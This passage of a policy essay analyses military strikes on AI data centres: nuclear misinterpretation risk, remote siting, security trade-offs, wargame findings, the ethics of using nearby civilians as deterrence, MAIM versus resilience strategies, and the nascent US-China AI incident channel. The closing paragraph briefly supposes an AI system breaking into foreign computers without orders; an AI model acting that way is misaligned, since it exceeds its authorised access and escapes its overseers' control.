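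The United States has faced the same difficulty with its own weapons. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles, but Congress refused to fund the plan, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. Russia took a precaution against such a mistake in November 2024, when it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead. According to the Kremlin, it notified Washington 30 minutes in advance. An attacker could give similar notice before striking a data centre, since the target cannot be moved, but this could help prevent a mistake only if the victim believed the notice.

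A strike on an inland data centre may be riskier than a strike on a coastal one. Cruise missiles from a ship or submarine could reach a site near the sea. Some cruise missiles can carry nuclear warheads, but a few of them look less like the opening of a nuclear war than an intercontinental missile does. An attacker across an ocean has fewer options against a site well inland, such as Abilene or Richland Parish. Since many of the largest American cities are on or near a coast, advice to avoid cities will often lead companies to places that only China's most alarming missiles could reach.

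Empty land suits missile silos as well as data centres. Developers have announced a very large AI campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the local air force base is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles spread across three states. Inner Mongolia has both data centres and one of the new silo fields that researchers identified from satellite pictures in 2021. A missile heading for a data centre in either region could, in its last minutes, look like an attack on the country's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which uses silo siting as its model for data centres, does not cover what happens if both are in the same places.

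The risk of nuclear escalation depends heavily on the number of missiles. Suppose that launching a nuclear response immediately would lead to a war in which the victim loses 300 units. Waiting would bring no loss if the incoming missiles are conventional, and a loss of 500 units if they are the start of an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear arsenal. The victim should then wait unless it is more than 60 per cent sure that its arsenal is under attack. One or two missiles could not destroy an arsenal of hundreds, so no sensible adviser would be that sure. Thirty missiles heading for a region with silos might make an adviser sure enough to recommend launching. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, which suggests that governments can tolerate uncertainty about a single missile.

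Warhead ambiguity also weakens the objection to remote siting. Delaney thinks the risk of misinterpretation might make China especially reluctant to use long-range missiles. If so, an inland campus is still strongly protected with no one living nearby, and a strike on it is less usable than its low death toll suggests. But an attacker may have other ways to reach it. In June 2025 Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases thousands of kilometres from its border with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. Such drones would look nothing like a nuclear attack, but destroying a large campus would take many of them.

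### When only missiles are left

Good security against hackers and spies could make a missile strike more likely. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level of protection for AI models on RAND's scale, meant to withstand the most capable states. Outsiders who can break into a project can see how far it has progressed and disrupt it quietly. Without that access, a frightened government may have to choose between trusting its rival and bombing it.

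Suppose a government is determined to delay a project and tries hacking first. Hacking works 70 per cent of the time against a poorly protected laboratory and 20 per cent of the time against a well protected one. If it fails, the government launches missiles in 30 per cent of cases. The chance of a missile strike is then 9 per cent for the poorly protected laboratory and 24 per cent for the well protected one. Better security also removes some of the milder steps that might show each side how serious the other is, so the first sabotage anyone notices could be an explosion.

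There are good reasons to protect AI projects from attack, though. Criminals and other governments could exploit the same weaknesses, and hacking is so common that easy targets would presumably attract much more of it. If three governments instead of one tried to sabotage the poorly protected laboratory, the chance that at least one of them launched missiles would rise to about 25 per cent, roughly the same as for the secure one. A government that fails to break in may also give up instead of escalating. However, Wildeford and Delaney note that China could keep up by stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A rival that had stolen the latest model would be less afraid of falling behind and would have less reason to bomb anything. One of MAIM's proponents, replying to their article, even counted such theft as a form of sabotage, because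 it narrows the gap between the two countries.

The argument is more persuasive when data centres are also remote. Companies want strong security to protect their secrets, and many want rural sites for power and land. Together, these make hacking harder and reduce the number of people a missile would kill. Delaney's suggestions for people who prefer MAIM pair remote siting with weaker security. Anyone who recommends remote siting without weaker security is shifting the threat towards missiles.

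### What wargames have found so far

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from gaining dominance, so wargames are one of the few ways to study what might happen. RAND has designed one called Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) lists the questions the game explores: when competitors might resort to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND is particularly concerned that preventive attacks could lead to war and catastrophic escalation. It presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too early to treat them as estimates of how likely an attack is.

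In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, secret sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either, a result MIRI calls a "stable dynamic". This is more reassuring about escalation than about whether MAIM would work. If real governments behaved this way, most of the conflict would stay at the lower levels of escalation, where a data centre's location hardly matters. But kinetic strikes did not halt AI development in the exercises either, so a government that expected one strike to be enough could have to choose between stopping and striking again.

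Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) found a similar pattern in *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Cyberwarfare was widespread, but players used it mostly for espionage. The paper draws on the experience of the people who ran the games, and MIRI describes what one observer had come across, so neither source can give reliable rates of escalation.

Wargames may also exaggerate how readily people act. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson argue that games push players towards action in a way that real life does not. People who have set aside an afternoon for a wargame are unlikely to choose to do nothing, whereas presidents in real crises often do. League and Dawson also point out that many wargames, including those in which AI models play the leaders, have few runs and leave important variables uncontrolled.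 They call for games that work more like scientific experiments, with enough runs to test a specific hypothesis. To test remote siting in this way, researchers could run the same crisis many times and change only whether the campus is in a suburb or a desert. They would need to continue each game past the first strike to see whether the attacker struck again.

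## Ways to discourage attack without leaving civilians exposed

If the presence of nearby civilians deters attacks, a government that moves its data centres away from them gives up some protection. It could refuse to move them for that reason, but this raises the question of whether a state may leave people in danger because doing so deters an attack.

### Babies on the bumpers

Paul Ramsey, an American Protestant theologian, asked a similar question about nuclear weapons. His two books in the 1960s helped to revive the subject of just war, according to Providence (2019). Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby tied to the front bumper and is driving carefully. He thought this would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent people merely as a means of restraining drivers.

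In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that Ramsey's analogy of babies tied to car bumpers to deter reckless driving missed what was wrong with nuclear deterrence. The babies would suffer terribly, like the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains in the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs, but Americans and Russians lived normal lives under the nuclear threat. Walzer thought the wrong lay in a nuclear state's intention to kill millions of people if deterrence failed, since no driver in Ramsey's example plans to kill a baby. He compared nuclear deterrence to a police force threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer.

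Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers so that people drive carefully. Putting a data centre in a suburb is closer to that than to threatening a city with missiles. The government does not threaten the residents, any killing would be done by the attacker, and the residents live normally, so Walzer's main complaint about deterrence does not apply. But one of his criticisms of Ramsey does. Ramsey wanted to aim nuclear weapons only at military targets and rely on the unavoidable civilian deaths to deter the enemy. Walzer answered that anyone who relies on those deaths must accept responsibility for them. A government that kept its chips in a suburb because a strike there would kill the residents would be relying on civilian deaths too.

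The best reply is that the restraint may save more people than it endangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an urban site has a 1 per cent chance of being struck over ten years, that one such strike in five leads to a war that kills 100,000 people, and that a strike on a remote site is half as likely to lead to that war. With the death tolls from the earlier worked example (260 in the city and 62 in the countryside), the expected toll for the urban site is about 203 deaths. If moving the site raises the chance of a strike to 3 per cent, the expected toll rises to about 302. On these assumptions, moving the site saves lives only if it less than doubles the chance of a strike.

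The neighbours could fairly object to this calculation. Each of the 20,000 people near the urban site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a strike. Keeping the site there lowers each one's chance of dying in the wider war by about 3 in 10 million, even if all of that war's victims would have come from their own country of 340 million. Moving the site would be unfair too, because each rural neighbour would face a 3 in 10,000 chance of dying in a strike. But there are only 200 of them, and a company that spends billions on chips could afford to buy their homes.

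The reply seems good enough to excuse a government that keeps old urban sites running while it looks for something better. It does not justify putting a new site in a suburb so that nearby civilians deter attack, which would also break the ban on human shields if the site served the military. Walzer considered nuclear deterrence a bad arrangement but tolerated it because he thought there might be no other practical one between suspicious states, whereas the owners of data centres have other options.

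### Retaliation and foreign stakes

A government can threaten to retaliate wherever its data centres are. In the earlier model of the attacker's decision, moving a site out of a city reduced the attacker's expected loss from a strike by 4 units, because fewer civilians would die. A threat of retaliation that raised the expected loss by 4 units would restore the original deterrent without putting city residents back in danger.

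But the attacker has to believe the pledge. Suppose that without a pledge, retaliation and other consequences would do the attacker 6 units of harm, so it would need to be 67 per cent sure that its rival had crossed the red line before striking the remote site. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that a president would keep the pledge, the pledge adds 1 unit to the harm it expects instead of 4, and it strikes once it is 83 per cent sure. The pledge still helps, but much less than the neighbours did.

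Emily Harding of CSIS wants Washington to treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States, without specifying which companies are covered. She thinks this vagueness would protect more companies while leaving the government free to choose its response. But an attacker could also guess that an isolated campus was not covered. Harding suggests that the government consider acting as a backup insurer where policies exclude acts of war. That would help owners recover from a strike, but it would also make them more willing to build within range of missiles.

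Foreign ownership might also protect a data centre, because an attacker could hesitate to make an enemy of a second country. But Iran probably hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf partly because they were American. Foreign staff seem to matter more. Israel timed its raid on the Osirak reactor to avoid them, though their presence did not stop the raid.

Foreign engineers at a desert campus would also be people put at risk to deter an attack, but they would be adults who knew the risk and could refuse the job. That is morally better than relying on the residents of a suburb. Their presence would probably add little protection, though, because a warning before the strike would give them time to leave.

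A rival might hesitate more to attack a data centre if its own companies depended on it. American policy is moving away from such dependence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

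### Making a strike pointless

Retaliation leaves an attacker worse off. An owner can also practise deterrence by denial, which means hardening its buildings, spreading its chips over many sites and keeping spare capacity so that an attacker gains less from a strike. These measures don't depend on civilians living nearby, so they suit remote sites well.

Spreading the chips across several remote sites makes a strike on any one of them less worthwhile. If destroying a single campus is worth 10 units to the attacker, destroying one of five remote sites that share the same chips is worth only about 2, far less than the 8 units the attacker loses by striking a remote site. The attacker could try to destroy all five, but with an 80 per cent chance of success at each, it would destroy the whole set only about a third of the time. Five simultaneous strikes would also look much more like the start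 of a war than one would. Every site has to be remote, or an attacker that wants to destroy them all will have to bomb a populated area.

This protection is expensive, and companies may not buy enough of it because much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore argues that the government should designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and fund research into protecting the infrastructure (ARI, 2026).

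Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, published in April 2026, builds a national strategy on resilience of this kind. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Neither of the two main measures depends on a promise from China, which is a considerable advantage when the two governments trust each other so little.

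### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr gives promises a larger role. He calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium", presents it as a tentative idea, and gives it four elements:

- **Restraint:** the United States and China formally commit themselves not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington also holds back in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that Beijing does not expect subjugation.
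- **Intelligence:** the United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes and about who is behind any attack.
- **Investment:** it keeps developing and using AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience:** it hides, disperses, defends and duplicates its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual Assured Destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM keeps states permanently ready to strike first. Mazarr wants the United States to keep a guaranteed ability to retaliate with many different tools, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right, both countries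 already have much of that ability to retaliate.

Two of Mazarr's elements conflict. He wants the best possible knowledge of China's AI programmes but also wants to hide parts of America's. If China followed the same advice, each side would know less about the other, and fear of a hidden project could lead a government to strike on poor evidence. Dispersal and spare capacity would protect an American project with less of this risk than concealment would.

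The promises are also weak on their own, as Mazarr concedes. A government could break one quickly, and doing so at a remote site would kill few people. A narrower pledge to spare any data centre that the other country had declared and opened to inspectors might be easier to believe. India and Pakistan have a similar arrangement, exchanging lists of the nuclear sites they promise not to attack. Owners would then have a reason to declare their projects, and the threat against undeclared ones would remain. A remote campus that only trains models is well suited to this, because inspectors would have fewer users and purposes to check. Satellite companies have already photographed the largest American sites, so the United States would reveal little by sharing a list, though China would probably reveal more.

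### The case for staying vulnerable

MAIM's supporters recommend nearly the opposite of what Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller advise on AI infrastructure. They want the most dangerous projects to stay visible and within rivals' reach, since a rival that can stop a bid for dominance has less reason to panic about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the pursuit of superintelligence gives states reasons to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. On that view, hardening a data centre protects the project a rival fears without reducing that fear.

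One more set of invented numbers illustrates how the two positions differ. Suppose a successful strike is worth 10 units to the attacker and nine attempts in ten succeed. An attempt is then worth 9, slightly more than the 8 the attacker loses by striking a remote site. Hardening and spare capacity that cut the chance of success to 30 per cent reduce the attempt's value to 3, and the attacker gives up. But if the attacker becomes so alarmed by a project it can hardly stop that it now values success at 30 units, an attempt is worth 9 again and the protection no longer deters it.

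Which side is right depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. If it comes in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, protecting a data centre should not triple rivals' fear, and resilience is clearly the better approach. If a few months of automated research could be decisive, MAIM's supporters have the better argument. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

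Resilience plans also have a timing problem, because underground or dispersed sites take years to build and the old ones remain easy to hit in the meantime. A frightened rival could reason as Begin did about Osirak and strike while it still can. A government that chose resilience would do well to add spare capacity early and quietly reassure its rivals before announcing that its projects would soon be unstoppable.

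In the table, "low" risk to civilians assumes that the site is remote and that the strike does not start a wider war.

| Approach | Risk to civilians | Attacker's cost | Rival's fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data centres in cities | High for the neighbours | Higher, because of the deaths | Little change |
| Declare that attacks will bring retaliation | Low | Higher, if the attacker believes it | Little change, unless it seems to shelter a race |
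| Add foreign owners or staff | Low, but shifted onto the staff | Higher, if their government would respond | Lower, if the rival can use the site |
| Harden, disperse and duplicate | Low | Higher, and each strike gains less | Higher |
| Combine inspection with no-strike pledges | Low | Higher, because breaking a pledge harms its maker's reputation | Lower, if inspectors see enough |
| Follow MAIM and keep remote sites vulnerable | Low | Low | Lower, because the rival can stop the project |

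Retaliation, spare capacity and inspection can be combined, and each makes up for a weakness in another. Spare capacity still protects an owner whose threats to retaliate nobody believes, and inspection can reduce some of the fear that spare capacity creates.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started talking about AI incidents, but they are not publicly known to have discussed strikes on data centres. On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but described the dialogue as being about AI rather than superintelligence. Both statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

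Such a channel is useful only if each government knows what is happening in its own companies. In October, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's AI companies supply the information the channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several agencies.

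Six weeks after the announcement, the channel was still a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a gala in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two countries intended to share testing methods.

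Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If both kept to this, it would rule out a system that automatically launched missiles at a suspicious training run. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. China's official news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes.

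Contacts between the two armed forces have grown as well. Defence officials spent two days in Washington in early November discussing crisis communications. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was going slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The official in that headline is Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, who also said at the start of December that the United States was not seeking regime change. This is the kind of reassurance Mazarr recommends, but Colby gave it at a public discussion, and a later official could easily disown it.

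As of early December, a search had found no sign that the incident channel was in use. Once it works, the two governments could use it to talk after an incident such as a data centre fire, or an AI system breaking into foreign computers without orders, before either concluded that the other had attacked. The channel would not increase the harm an attacker suffers for a deliberate strike or reduce what it gains. Doing that would require a separate agreement to leave each other's data centres alone, and there is no public sign that either government has proposed one.
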